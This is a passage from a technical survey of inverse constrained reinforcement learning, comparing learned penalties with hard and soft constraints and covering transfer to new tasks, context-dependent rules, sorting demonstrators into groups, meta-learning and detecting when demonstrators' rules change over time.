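Lindner and colleagues prove that inverse reinforcement learning can't always avoid this problem. In a version of their example, a delivery firm has two roads into town, one past a school and one past a hospital, and may send at most half its vans along each, so it must split them evenly. Any reward that makes an even split optimal must be the same for both roads, which makes sending every van past the school optimal too.

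A planner that also maximises entropy would break this tie correctly, since an even split is the most random choice. With $\beta=1$ and only roads A and B, it would also reproduce the driver's one trip in ten on A if the penalty on A were 3.2. But if roadworks then put A ahead of B by 5 points instead of 1, the planner would use A on 86% of trips with the same penalty.

For a hard constraint, the budget is zero and costs are never negative, so no policy can meet the proof's condition of staying strictly below the budget. With finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty is still enough, because the problem is then a linear program, and in a linear program the best value under the constraint always equals the best value under a suitably chosen penalty.

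This may not hold with continuous actions. Suppose a robot earns $\sqrt{x}$ points for going $x$ metres over a line and loses $\lambda$ points per metre as a penalty. Its best choice is $x=1/(4\lambda^2)$. With $\lambda=10$, it goes 2.5 millimetres over the line, and no finite penalty stops it from crossing completely.

### The same penalty in a new task

Suppose cutting in gains 5 points on every demonstrated trip, but the drivers never do it. A penalty of 6 explains this, because cutting in would lose them a point overall. In a new task where cutting in gains 20 points, the same penalty leaves a gain of 14, so the learner cuts in. A constraint with a budget of zero forbids cutting in on both tasks.

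The demonstrations show only that the penalty is more than 5, so the learner could set it at 6,000. This would work whenever the penalty is certain to apply. But if a manoeuvre gains 20 points and has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, the expected penalty is only 6 points, so the learner takes the risk. A very large penalty also prevents behaviour that a soft constraint permits, such as using road A on one trip in ten.

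Lindner and colleagues need only two tasks to prove that tasks with soft constraints may have no shared penalty. Suppose that in the delivery firm's first task, both roads are equally good. For an even split to be among the best policies, any penalty must be the same for both roads. In the second task, the hospital road is better by 1 point, so its penalty must be larger by 1. No shared penalty can meet both conditions. If the firm instead keeps one cost for using the hospital road and multiplies it by 0 in the first task and 1 in the second, as in Kim and colleagues' multi-task game, an even split is among the best policies in both tasks. The firm still needs the limit of one half, because the multiplier only makes the roads equally attractive.

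Hard constraints don't lead to this contradiction when there are finitely many tasks, states and actions. The largest penalty needed for any one task will work for all of them. The learner just has to know about the task that most rewards breaking the constraint.

Lindner and colleagues also tested inverse reinforcement learning on grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells. None of the three versions they tried learned safe policies, including one that had the demonstrators' true rewards and only had to learn a shared penalty.

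In the researchers' driving simulator, inverse reinforcement learning earned a decent reward and usually avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered the reward. But it broke speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers combined the learned penalty with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

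### Removing one of the three searches

These results are about reusing a penalty. A learner could still use inverse reinforcement learning to find the cost and then treat it as a constraint in later tasks, as Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth propose in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Hugessen and colleagues start from Kim and colleagues' game with a single task, which has three nested searches, for a cost, a multiplier and a policy. The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the candidate cost functions form a cone, meaning that every non-negative multiple of a candidate is also a candidate, then $\lambda c$ is itself a candidate. The learner can therefore fix $\lambda$ at 1 and search only for the cost and the policy. This leaves two nested searches, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Hugessen and colleagues prove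 that if rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with any weights allowed, a solution to the inverse reinforcement learning problem also solves the constraint problem.

Anwar and colleagues' network doesn't meet the condition because its outputs always lie between 0 and 1. Using a cone has a drawback, because a cone is unbounded and Kim and colleagues' proof about regret requires a bounded set of candidates. Hugessen and colleagues reply that the proof often doesn't cover methods that use neural networks anyway.

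They also made practical changes to the learning algorithm:

- **Positive costs:** The learned cost should only discourage behaviour. The basic version cuts off the network's output below 0 and above 20. The full version discourages negative values more gently, and also penalises any cost on the demonstrator's own steps.
- **Separate value estimates:** In the full version, one network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. The reward stays the same during training, while the cost keeps changing.
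- **Resets:** Early in training, the learner knows the reward but not yet the cost, so it may learn to ignore the rule and have trouble changing later. The full version periodically resets the last layer of the network that estimates future cost.

Penalising any cost on the demonstrator's steps makes sense for a hard constraint, but a demonstrator can incur some cost and still obey a soft constraint.

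Hugessen and colleagues tested both versions on the five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark, with five training runs each. They compared them with the benchmark's adversarial method and with the benchmark's implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method. They summarized the results across all the robots with four statistics, including the mean and median.

The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than Anwar and colleagues' method on three of the four statistics. The full version also earned significantly more feasible reward on all four. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from the new way of keeping costs positive. Separate estimates and resets helped slightly when used together, but neither helped alone.

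The results for individual robots are less clear. On three of the five, at least one version earned clearly more reward with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the differences were within the margin of error.

The researchers also trained on HalfCheetah demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the rule. Both the full version and Anwar and colleagues' method had violation rates near zero. The full version earned more reward, but the difference was significant only when 20% of the runs broke the rule.

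Removing the search for $\lambda$ may not explain the improvement, because Hugessen and colleagues also trained policies with a different algorithm than the benchmark did. When they used that algorithm with the three-search method, none of the six combinations of learning rates they tried worked consistently. They acknowledge that they can't conclude the simpler method is always better. They also left out the benchmark's variational method, one of its stronger performers.

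All these tests used the same task and environment as the demonstrations. For a new task, Hugessen and colleagues recommend using the learned function as a constraint and finding a new multiplier. In the earlier example, the learner would keep the cost of 6 for cutting in and raise the multiplier until it stopped cutting in, which would happen just above $20/6 \approx 3.33$.

### Correcting the reward or learning the cost

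Yue and colleagues compare inferring a constraint with learning a correction to the reward. The correction is a number for each state and action that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal when added to the known reward. They then add the same correction to the reward in a new environment.

One of their examples uses ten cells. The agent starts at S and earns 10 points for reaching G. Entering X is forbidden.

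```
G   .
.   .
X   .
.   .
S   .
```

From the cell below X, the direct route reaches G in three steps and the detour takes five. The discount factor is 0.7, so the direct route is worth $10\times0.7^2=4.9$ and the detour $10\times0.7^4=2.4$. A correction of −3 for entering X reduces the direct route's value to 1.9, so the agent takes the detour.

In the new environment, reaching G earns 20 points. The direct route is now worth $9.8-3=6.8$ and the detour 4.8, so the agent goes through X. (Yue and colleagues also make some moves random, which lowers the detour to 4.0, but doubling the reward is enough on its own to send the agent through X.) Any correction larger than 2.5 points would have worked in the original environment, but the new reward requires about 5.

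For hard constraints, they prove that an inferred cost still rules out a forbidden action in the new environment. The guarantee covers only actions that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's choice in both environments. It wouldn't cover road C if the learner had seen only trips to the town, because the learner would assign C no cost and might use it to reach the station.

Soft constraints have no such guarantee. Suppose there is no discounting, the true cost of entering a cell is 1, and the budget is 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 rules out a path that always enters the cell. In a new environment, the agent slips on 10% of attempts and misses the cell. The path's true expected cost is now 0.9, which is over budget, but its learned expected cost is $0.9\times0.85=0.765$, so the agent would take the path and break the rule.

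Changing only the reward doesn't cause this error. In one test with a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues increased the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The learned cost was safe at every value, but the reward correction was safe only up to 1.4.

### How much data does each one need?

A learner that corrects the reward only has to make the demonstrator's actions look best. To infer a constraint, it also has to work out which of the other actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's. Yue and colleagues derive upper limits on the number of samples each method needs, leaving out logarithmic factors:

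$$n_{\text{correction}}\lesssim\frac{4\gamma^2R^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{constraint}}\lesssim\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R$ is the largest reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The term $\sigma$ is large if some action earns only slightly more or less than the demonstrator's, because the learner then needs precise estimates to tell which action earns more.

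The upper limit on the data needed to infer a constraint has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 at $\gamma=0.7$ and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. But upper limits don't prove that inferring a constraint takes that much more data. The permitted errors also apply to different things, a correction in one case and a cost in the other.

In tests on four 7-by-7 grids, correcting the reward converged faster than learning costs in the original environments. In new environments with 2 to 15 times as much reward at the goal and twice as many random moves, the corrected rewards led to unsafe policies, while the policies using learned costs became safe and earned about as much as the demonstrator.

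The researchers found a similar pattern on HalfCheetah after increasing the reward by 10% and adding noise to the robot's observations. They changed both at once, so we can't tell which change caused the violations. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

In their ten-cell example, Yue and colleagues keep the correction at its original size, whereas Hugessen and colleagues recommend finding a new multiplier. The failure in that example therefore counts against reusing a fixed penalty, not against using inverse reinforcement learning to find a cost. Multiplying a valid correction by a larger number might still not work, because the correction may penalise harmless actions that the demonstrator didn't take, or add reward to the ones the demonstrator did take, and a larger multiplier would strengthen these effects too.

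Safety alone is easy to achieve by forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do, so Yue and colleagues also ask when a learned cost leads to a nearly optimal policy in a new environment. They build on a 2024 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour about transferring rewards. Their theorem assumes that the true constraint stays the same, that the planner maximises reward plus entropy, and that every policy has some chance of reaching every permitted state. The policy is then nearly optimal if the learned cost is accurate, the dynamics are similar, and the cost would work well with the new reward under the old dynamics. One of the constants in the bound shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows, so on long tasks the bound may be too loose to certify a particular policy.

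### When the reward is unknown too

The methods above all use a known reward. If the learner has to infer both the reward and the constraint, one task can't separate them. Suppose a demonstrator's best policy uses up the whole budget, with multiplier $\lambda$. For any $\delta$ between 0 and $\lambda$,

$$r-\lambda c=(r-\delta c)-(\lambda-\delta)c .$$

The same policy is therefore also optimal for a demonstrator with reward $r-\delta c$, the same budget, and a multiplier of $\lambda-\delta$. The driver who uses road A on one trip in ten may have no dislike of A and a multiplier of 1, or may dislike A by 0.4 points and have a multiplier of 0.6. The driver may also dislike A by a full point, in which case the two roads are equally good and using A on one trip in ten is just a habit.

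Suppose B then becomes 5 points worse. Under either of the first two explanations, the driver still uses A on only one trip in ten, because the limit still applies. If there was never a limit, the driver now always uses A. A learner that keeps the limit can therefore be wrong about how much the driver dislikes A without breaking the rule, though it may earn less reward. If it mistakes the limit for a dislike, it will break the rule once A's advantage over B is large enough.

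Demonstrations with different temptations can help to distinguish a rule from a dislike. If drivers refuse to cut in for 5, 20 and 100 points, a dislike could explain this only if it were worth more than 100 points. The learner must know something about the reward to recognise these temptations. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the rule is the same for everyone while preferences differ, and Jang and colleagues assume that the task's reward depends only on certain features. According to Lindner and colleagues, a 2020 method by Chou, Ozay and Berenson can handle a reward whose formula contains some unknown numbers, but it must know the dynamics completely.

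Rewards are hard to transfer even when there is no constraint. Yue and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Rolland and colleagues that a reward is guaranteed to transfer to any dynamics only if the learner has identified it up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues get closer to identifying the reward this precisely by observing several demonstrators who share it but face sufficiently different dynamics. A similar approach to constraints would also need demonstrators who share a rule.

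### When is a penalty enough?

A fixed penalty is enough if the robot will repeat the demonstrated task in the same environment, the rule is a hard constraint, and a finite penalty can enforce it. It can also work in new tasks if the designer knows the largest possible gain from breaking the rule and the smallest chance of being penalised for it. For a soft constraint, the robot needs the budget as well, or a planner whose randomness matches the demonstrator's.

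If the reward may change, the robot should keep the cost and the budget and find a new multiplier for each task. Inverse reinforcement learning can supply the cost, as long as the learner prevents it from also rewarding the demonstrator's habits. But the robot must then solve a constrained problem in every new task, so Hugessen and colleagues' method makes the rule easier to learn but no easier to follow later. If the dynamics change, a new multiplier may not be enough, because the cost itself may depend on the old dynamics, such as the old car's stopping distance.

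This advice assumes that the demonstrators would keep the rule no matter how much they could gain by breaking it. If they would cut in for 20 points but not for 5, the penalty of 6 predicts their behaviour correctly and the hard constraint doesn't.

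## Can a learned constraint depend on the situation and the person?

A rule that drivers never break can still change with the weather. Suppose drivers stay at least 10 metres behind the car in front on dry roads and at least 30 metres on wet ones. A learner that sees all the trips but not the weather can't infer a hard constraint of more than 10 metres, because the dry trips rule out anything stricter. A car that kept to this limit, which is correct only for dry roads, would follow dangerously closely on wet ones.

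Collecting more trips doesn't help. With 99 wet trips and a single dry trip at 10 metres, the limit is still 10 metres. Let $F_k$ be everything the rule forbids in context $k$, and suppose the demonstrations in each context cover everything that its rule permits. Any hard constraint that fits all the demonstrations then satisfies

$$F_{\text{pooled}}\subseteq F_1\cap F_2\cap\dots\cap F_K .$$

A constraint that ignores context can forbid only what every context forbids. Shah and colleagues build this into their algorithm, which considers forbidding a state only if no demonstrator of any kind visited it. This suits a rule that binds everyone in every task, but not one that depends on conditions such as the weather.

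A soft constraint fits the pooled trips better but can be just as dangerous. Suppose 80% of the trips are on dry roads, and drivers always come closer than 30 metres on those but never in the rain. A soft constraint that allows gaps under 30 metres on up to 80% of trips matches the data exactly. But this limit doesn't depend on the weather, so a robot that drives only in the rain could follow too closely on 80% of its trips and still satisfy it.

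### When the learner knows the context

If the data include the weather, the cost and the budget can both depend on it. With $\kappa$ for the context, the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t,\kappa)\Big]\le\epsilon(\kappa)\quad\text{for every }\kappa .$$

Because the limit applies separately in each context, a robot can't save up its budget on dry days and spend it on wet ones.

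A constraint that depends on the weather needs no new theory, because the weather can be part of the state. Gaurav and colleagues included speed in the state and learned a constraint that requires a longer gap when traffic is faster.

Sometimes the rule only appears to change. If drivers always leave enough room to stop, the gap divided by the stopping distance is at least 1 on every road, so a single limit on that ratio covers both kinds of weather. The two cars with different brakes present the same problem. But a speed limit that applies outside a school only on school days does change. The road and the car are the same on Sunday, so no choice of physical variables would remove the need to know the day.

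Mronga and Kirchner (2020), in *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation*, tried to predict how a task should change in contexts that nobody had demonstrated. They taught a two-armed industrial robot by moving its arms by hand. They use "constraint" to mean a target for the controller, not a forbidden region. Each target describes how two parts of the setup, such as the two grippers, should move relative to each other, and has a weight that sets how closely the controller should follow it.

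Their model is a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clusters:

$$P(v,x,\kappa)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Here $x$ is the relative position and orientation of the two parts, $v$ is their relative velocity, and $\kappa$ is the context, such as the object's width and whether the robot may tilt it. Cluster $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and a share $q_k$ of the data. The researchers allowed up to 50 clusters and used a Dirichlet process, a prior that pushes the shares of unnecessary clusters towards zero. In a new context, the robot uses the model's expected velocity for that context and its current position, moves a small step, and repeats.

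The weights come from how much the demonstrations vary:

$$w_j=1-\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\bar\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of quantity $j$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of any quantity. People polishing a table move their hands freely across the surface but hardly at all towards or away from it. Movement across the surface therefore gets a low weight, and distance from the surface gets a high one.

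The robot had three tasks: turning an object (14 contexts), carrying a bulky object together with a person (6), and fitting a tube to a connector (3). There were ten demonstrations in each context. After training on objects 30, 40 and 50 cm wide, the model could predict the movements for widths of 35 and 45 cm. It also predicted how to turn an object anticlockwise with both arms after seeing only one-armed turns and clockwise two-armed turns. When Mronga and Kirchner left out each of ten turning contexts, one at a time, and predicted it from the others, the average error was about 2 cm.

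The weights changed with the context too. The weight on the carried object's angle dropped during the movement when the robot and the person were allowed to tilt the object, but stayed high when they weren't. The learned weights also gave smaller errors than equal weights or a strict ranking learned from the same demonstrations. The ranking did badly partly because the robot had 18 quantities to control and only 14 joints, which left little freedom for the lowest-ranked targets. Mronga and Kirchner note that they hadn't designed the demonstrations to show a ranking.

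These errors measure how well the robot copied a movement, not whether it kept a rule. Low variation is weaker evidence of a rule than someone passing up a reward. If everyone puts the cup in the same spot out of habit, the model gives that spot a high weight, even though nobody would object to another. Mronga and Kirchner therefore advise demonstrators to vary, as much as they can, whatever doesn't matter. A teacher in a laboratory can follow this advice, but it doesn't help with recordings of ordinary traffic.

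### Working out what counts as context

Mronga and Kirchner chose the context variables themselves and labelled every demonstration by hand. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) has the learner work out which parts of the state matter. It learns rewards from people's choices, not constraints from demonstrations, but the problem is the same. For example, a robot arm should keep away from a hot stove but can pass over a cold one.

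Their method has a person compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove, or whether the two are equal. If the stove is off in both, the person should answer "equal" at any distance, which teaches the learner that distance matters only when there is heat. From these answers it learns a calibrated feature, the original distance adjusted for the heat. Further questions establish how much this person cares about keeping away from the stove compared with, say, not spilling coffee on a laptop.

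Separating the two kinds of question lets the learner reuse the stove feature for someone with other priorities. In tests with simulated users and a simulated robot arm, the method needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as a method that learned from many tasks at once. But it also needs questions about individual features, and one experiment used 100 of those. In a user study, 12 participants were able to teach the robot how context should affect its behaviour, and they wanted different things. So the right gap may depend on the driver as well as the weather.

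Forsey-Smerek and colleagues adjust how much a feature counts but don't impose limits. A fixed limit on a calibrated feature would be a constraint that changes with the context, like the limit on the gap divided by the stopping distance.

### Describing the context in words

Some contexts are easier to describe in a sentence than as a list of numbers. For example, moving a full glass over a table is harmless unless there is a laptop on the table. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, keep a library of written safety rules and train a small model to choose the ones that apply. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes the scene in words. An encoder then turns the task and this description into one list of numbers, and each rule into another.

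Choosing the rules most similar to the task wouldn't be enough. A rule about liquids resembles any task with a cup, but it doesn't matter if the cup is empty. The model therefore places each rule at a point $x_i$ and uses the task and scene to draw a boundary between the points. Rule $i$ applies if

$$w^\top x_i+b>0,$$

where $w$ and $b$ depend on the task and scene. The same rule can be on one side of the boundary when the cup is full and on the other when it is empty.

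A planner then receives the chosen rules, and a second model inspects its plan. If the plan looks unsafe, the inspector corrects the list of rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot asks a person for help. The system also trains on the inspector's corrections and can add new rules to the library, once a reviewer has approved them. But if the inspector and the reviewer make the same mistake, it becomes training data.

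Wu and colleagues use examples labelled by people, rather than behaviour, to learn which rules apply. *From Words to Safety* (2025) turns language instructions into constraints that a safety filter enforces as a robot moves. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) is closer to inverse constraint learning. It proposes using text demonstrations to infer both a reward and constraints written in ordinary language, but its only test is a small proof of concept in a text-based navigation task.

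A learner could combine the two kinds of evidence. A language model could label the road "wet" from the view through the windscreen, and the learner could then infer the 30 metres from the recorded trips instead of relying on the language model for the distance. The learner also wouldn't have to discover from the trips alone that rain matters.

### Sorting demonstrators by their behaviour

If nobody recorded the context, the learner may still recover it from behaviour. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, give the example of trucks and cars, which need different gaps from other vehicles. Traffic recordings may label vehicles badly or not at all. Their method sorts the trips into groups and learns a constraint for each group.

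For every group $z$, the learner estimates $p(s,a\mid z)$, which describes how often members of that group take action $a$ in state $s$. It assigns a whole trip $\tau$ to the group that makes it most probable:

$$z(\tau)=\arg\max_z\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\log p(s,a\mid z).$$

Suppose trucks have a gap of more than 40 metres 80% of the time, and cars 40% of the time. One such gap is twice as likely for a truck as for a car, but ten in a row are about 1,000 times as likely, if each reading counts as separate evidence. A truck and a car may be doing exactly the same thing at a given moment, so Qiao and colleagues sort whole trips instead.

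The learner then updates each group's constraint much as Anwar and colleagues' method does, and trains a policy for each group. It rewards each policy for resembling typical behaviour in its own group and differing from the others. The learner uses runs from these policies to improve its estimates of $p(s,a\mid z)$, then sorts the demonstrations into groups again.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, each with two kinds of demonstrator. In the HalfCheetah test, one kind couldn't go more than three units behind the start, and the other couldn't go more than three units ahead of it. The two forbidden areas don't overlap, so a single hard constraint that fits both kinds can't forbid either area. The table shows how often the learned policies broke the rules for each kind.

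| Robot | One constraint for everyone | One constraint per group |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

The single-constraint figures come from Anwar and colleagues' method. Separate constraints helped on every robot, although the swimmer still broke its rules often. The robots in each pair ran in opposite directions, which should make them much easier to tell apart than a careful driver and a slightly less careful one. The method with separate constraints also recovered when the researchers deliberately put 20% of the demonstrations in the wrong group in the first round.

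In a preliminary test on a simulated motorway, some cars had to keep at least 20 metres from others, and some at least 40. Under the learned policies, cars in the 20-metre group stayed more than 20 metres away, and those in the 40-metre group mostly stayed more than 40 metres away. A single hard constraint for all the cars could have required no more than 20 metres.

Sorting finds groups of trips but doesn't explain them. If the groups turn out to be dry trips and wet trips, someone still has to notice the connection with the weather before a robot can know which constraint to use today. The method also assigns each trip to one group, so a trip where rain starts halfway would fit neither. A robot that is unsure which group applies could obey all the constraints at once, which here means keeping 40 metres. But if the constraints conflict, it may have no allowed action left.

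The groups may also differ in what they want rather than in what they are allowed to do. Suppose half the drivers on a dry road keep a 10-metre gap and half keep a 30-metre gap. Qiao and colleagues assume that everyone has the same known reward, so their approach would assign the second half a stricter rule. Shah and colleagues assume a shared constraint, so their approach would assign the second half a preference for larger gaps. Seeing how the 30-metre drivers behave when they are in a hurry would help to show which explanation is right.

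### Learning a new context from one demonstration

A robot may also enter a context for which it has only one or two demonstrations. *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) addresses this with meta-learning. The method uses demonstrations of many related tasks to find a good starting point for both the reward and the constraint, then adjusts them to the new task.

The starting point consists of reward parameters $\theta$ and cost parameters $\omega$. For a new task, the learner computes

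$$\varphi=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L,\qquad \eta=\arg\min_{\eta'}\ G(\eta';\varphi)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\eta'-\omega\|^2 .$$

$L$ is lower when the demonstrations are more probable, so the reward moves one step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that makes them more probable. $G$ is lower when the best policy under the learned reward and cost outperforms the demonstrator's by less. The last term penalises moving the cost parameters away from their starting point. During training, the learner looks for the $\theta$ and $\omega$ that give the best average results across all tasks after this adjustment.

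The value of $\lambda$ determines how far one context can depart from the rest. Suppose the only parameter is the gap, half the tasks call for 10 metres on dry roads and half for 30 on wet ones, and $G$ is half the squared distance from the right gap. The best starting point is 20 metres. With $\lambda=1$, the learner moves only halfway from there to the right gap, ending at 15 metres on dry roads and 25 on wet ones. More demonstrations on wet roads wouldn't help, because $G$ is an average over the demonstrations and doesn't grow with their number. A smaller $\lambda$ would help, but Liu and Zhu's convergence proof requires $\lambda$ to be above a certain size, which in this example is 1.

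They prove that training approaches a point where small changes to $\theta$ and $\omega$ no longer improve the average result, though this may not be the best possible starting point. If the starting point is within $\epsilon$ of the best, the extra loss on a new task is at most $\epsilon$ plus a constant times

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d(\mu_i,\mu_{\text{new}})+d\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i,\ \mu_{\text{new}}\Big).$$

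Here $m$ is the number of training tasks, and $\mu_i$ records how often the demonstrator of task $i$ takes each action in each state. The distance $d$ is 0 if two demonstrators behave identically and 2 if they never take the same action in the same state.

The guarantee is therefore strong only if the new task resembles the training tasks on average. Suppose half the training tasks are on dry roads and half on wet ones, with no overlap in behaviour, and the new task is exactly like the wet ones. Both terms in the bound are then 1, so it is far from zero even though the learner has seen this situation many times. Varied training tasks are more likely to include one that resembles the new task, but they also weaken the bound. The theory also assumes that all tasks have the same dynamics, so if roads differ in grip, the grip would have to be part of the state.

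Liu and Zhu tested the method on a real drone that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They used 50 training tasks and 10 new ones, each with the goal and obstacles in different places, and gave only one demonstration for each new task. The drone succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 62% without a starting point and 71% with a starting point fitted to all the training demonstrations together. The table shows how often the drone collided and how often three simulated robots broke constraints.

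| Test | Meta-learned starting point | Starting point from pooled data | No starting point | Meta-learned reward, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2% | 11% | 16% | 33% |
| Swimmer | 4% | 16% | 22% | 35% |
| HalfCheetah | 3% | 20% | 28% | 31% |
| Walker | 0% | 22% | 26% | 42% |

Pooled data helped, but a starting point chosen for how well it adapts helped much more. As in many of the earlier tests, though, these scores measure the robots' behaviour, not the accuracy of the learned constraints.

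### The price of another context

Every new context variable divides the data. Suppose a learner has 120 trips and distinguishes four kinds of weather, three levels of traffic, and day from night. That makes 24 contexts with an average of five trips each. Now suppose a rule forbids something drivers would otherwise do on 30% of trips. If nobody does it in 120 trips, that result is about $4\times10^{18}$ times as likely with the rule as without it. With five trips, the ratio is only about 6, so a learner that gave the rule a 10% chance beforehand would raise it to about 40%.

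Dividing the data also changes which mistake the learner is likely to make. A constraint fitted to all 120 trips may be too lax, because it permits whatever any context permits. A separate constraint for each context is more likely to be too strict, because five trips leave most of the safe options in that context untried. Teaching each context separately also takes many demonstrations. Mronga and Kirchner needed 230 for three tasks.

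The learner needs less data if it assumes a pattern. For example, it could assume that the required gap increases linearly with the amount of water on the road, so that it has to estimate only two numbers. If the gap is 10 metres on dry roads and 30 on soaked ones, it would predict 20 metres on a road halfway between. But if grip is already almost gone at that point, 20 metres is too little, and the learner can't detect the error from trips on dry and soaked roads alone.

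Leaving out a context that matters can be worse, because the learner can't detect the omission. A hard constraint becomes too lax. A method that allows for mistakes may instead treat the differences as noise, so that when drivers leave 30 metres, 20 of them count as error. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given imperfect demonstrations, their method will find some other constraint under which the demonstrations look optimal. Behaviour that depends on unrecorded weather could have the same effect.

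One warning sign is that the gaps cluster around two values, such as 10 and 30 metres, instead of one. Someone could then check whether the clusters match the weather, the type of vehicle or the driver. The clusters might also match the date, if drivers have changed their minds about how much room to leave.

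## What happens when the demonstrators' priorities change?

Suppose drivers in a town use a side street as a shortcut on 20% of their trips. Then a school opens on the street and they stop using it, although there is no sign against it. Years later the school closes, and they start using the shortcut again. A learner with dated recordings could in principle detect both changes, but it will usually take much longer to detect that the drivers stopped than that they started again.

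### Lifted rules and new rules

Let $p$ be the share of trips that would use the street if it were open. Under the maximum-entropy likelihood, $N$ trips that all avoid the street are $(1-p)^{-N}$ times as likely if it is banned as if it is open, but a single trip through it rules out a ban.

After the school closes, the first driver to use the shortcut shows that it isn't banned. With $p=0.2$, this takes five trips on average and has an 89% chance of happening within ten.

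Once the school opens, the learner sees only trips that take other streets, and each one multiplies the odds of a ban by just 1.25. Ten such trips multiply the odds by 9.3, which would raise a prior probability of 1% to about 9%. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 takes 31 trips, or 342 if drivers used the street on only 2% of trips before the school opened.

A single trip past the school rules out a ban only if drivers never break rules. If they break a ban on 1% of trips, that trip is only 20 times as likely without the ban as with it. It would still take about 14 trips that avoid the street to offset that evidence.

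This is the wrong way round for safety. The learner drops a rule almost at once and takes much longer to adopt one.

### Stale demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry's method rejects any constraint that a demonstration breaks. A single trip down the street before the school opened therefore prevents the method from inferring the ban, even if ten thousand later trips avoid the street.

Soft constraints have a milder version of this problem. If drivers used the street on 20 of 100 old trips and on none of 100 new ones, the average is 10%. A robot with that budget could drive past the school on one trip in ten, even though people no longer do.

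In their survey, Liu and colleagues say that constraints are especially hard to specify when they vary over time. But in the tests described so far, each demonstrator's rule stays the same throughout the demonstrations.

### Forgetting old trips

The simplest remedy is to keep only the most recent trips. With a window of ten trips, the learner can forbid the street once ten trips in a row have avoided it. But if the street is open, 11% of ten-trip windows contain no trip through it, and Scobee and Sastry's method would then forbid it by mistake. A window of 31 trips cuts that figure to 0.1%, but after the school opens, the learner has to wait for 31 trips in a row that avoid the street.

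Giving old trips less weight, instead of deleting them, doesn't work for hard constraints. A trip that violates a hard constraint has zero likelihood under that constraint. A weight of $w$ raises the likelihood to the power $w$, and $0^w$ is still zero for any positive $w$.

Giving older trips less weight does work for soft constraints. If each trip's weight falls by 5% with every new trip, then 30 trips after the school opens, the trips from before it opened have 21% of the total weight, and the budget for using the street has fallen from 20% to about 4%. The drawback is that the learner has to infer every rule from the equivalent of about 39 trips, however many it has recorded.

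A learner that corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction after each observation also gradually forgets older observations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses such a method for a reward that jumps at times the learner doesn't know, but it doesn't cover constraints. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) updates its estimate of a single reward session by session, which saves computation but doesn't track changes in the reward.

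### Detecting the change

The learner could also keep everything until it has evidence of a change, and then discard what came before. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats detection and adaptation as separate steps, and mentions a classic detection method, Page's CUSUM. CUSUM adds up the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative. To detect a new ban on the street, it adds $\ln 1.25$ for each trip that avoids the street and resets the total after any trip through it. The alarm therefore goes off once enough consecutive trips avoid the street.

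| Length of run that triggers the alarm | Average time between false alarms if the street stays open |
|---|---|
| 10 trips | 42 trips |
| 20 trips | about 430 trips |
| 31 trips | about 5,000 trips |

But a learner has to watch many places at once. With fifty streets like this one and a run of 31 trips, it would raise a false alarm somewhere about once every 100 trips. Noisy reward signals can also delay detection, according to the same paper.

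*Quickest change detection with unknown parameters* (2021) tests change detection on a simulated agent that switches between tasks at unknown times. After detecting a switch, the learner resets its estimates and looks for the next one. The learner requires either the reward for each task or observations labelled by task, so it is better at recognising changes between known goals than at discovering a new rule.

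Once all the trips are recorded, a learner can look for changes by fitting a separate constraint to every possible stretch of consecutive trips. A hundred trips contain 5,050 such stretches, and each requires solving a full inference problem. The learner must also limit how many changes it infers, because a rule that can change after every trip can fit any set of recordings. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles the same ambiguity in rewards by preferring explanations with few changes.

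### Letting beliefs drift

A Bayesian learner can allow for the rule changing between trips. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance, before each trip, that an open street has become forbidden, and the same chance that a forbidden street has reopened. After the last trip through the street, the learner must observe 14 trips that don't use it before the probability of a ban rises above 50%, and 26 before it reaches 90%.

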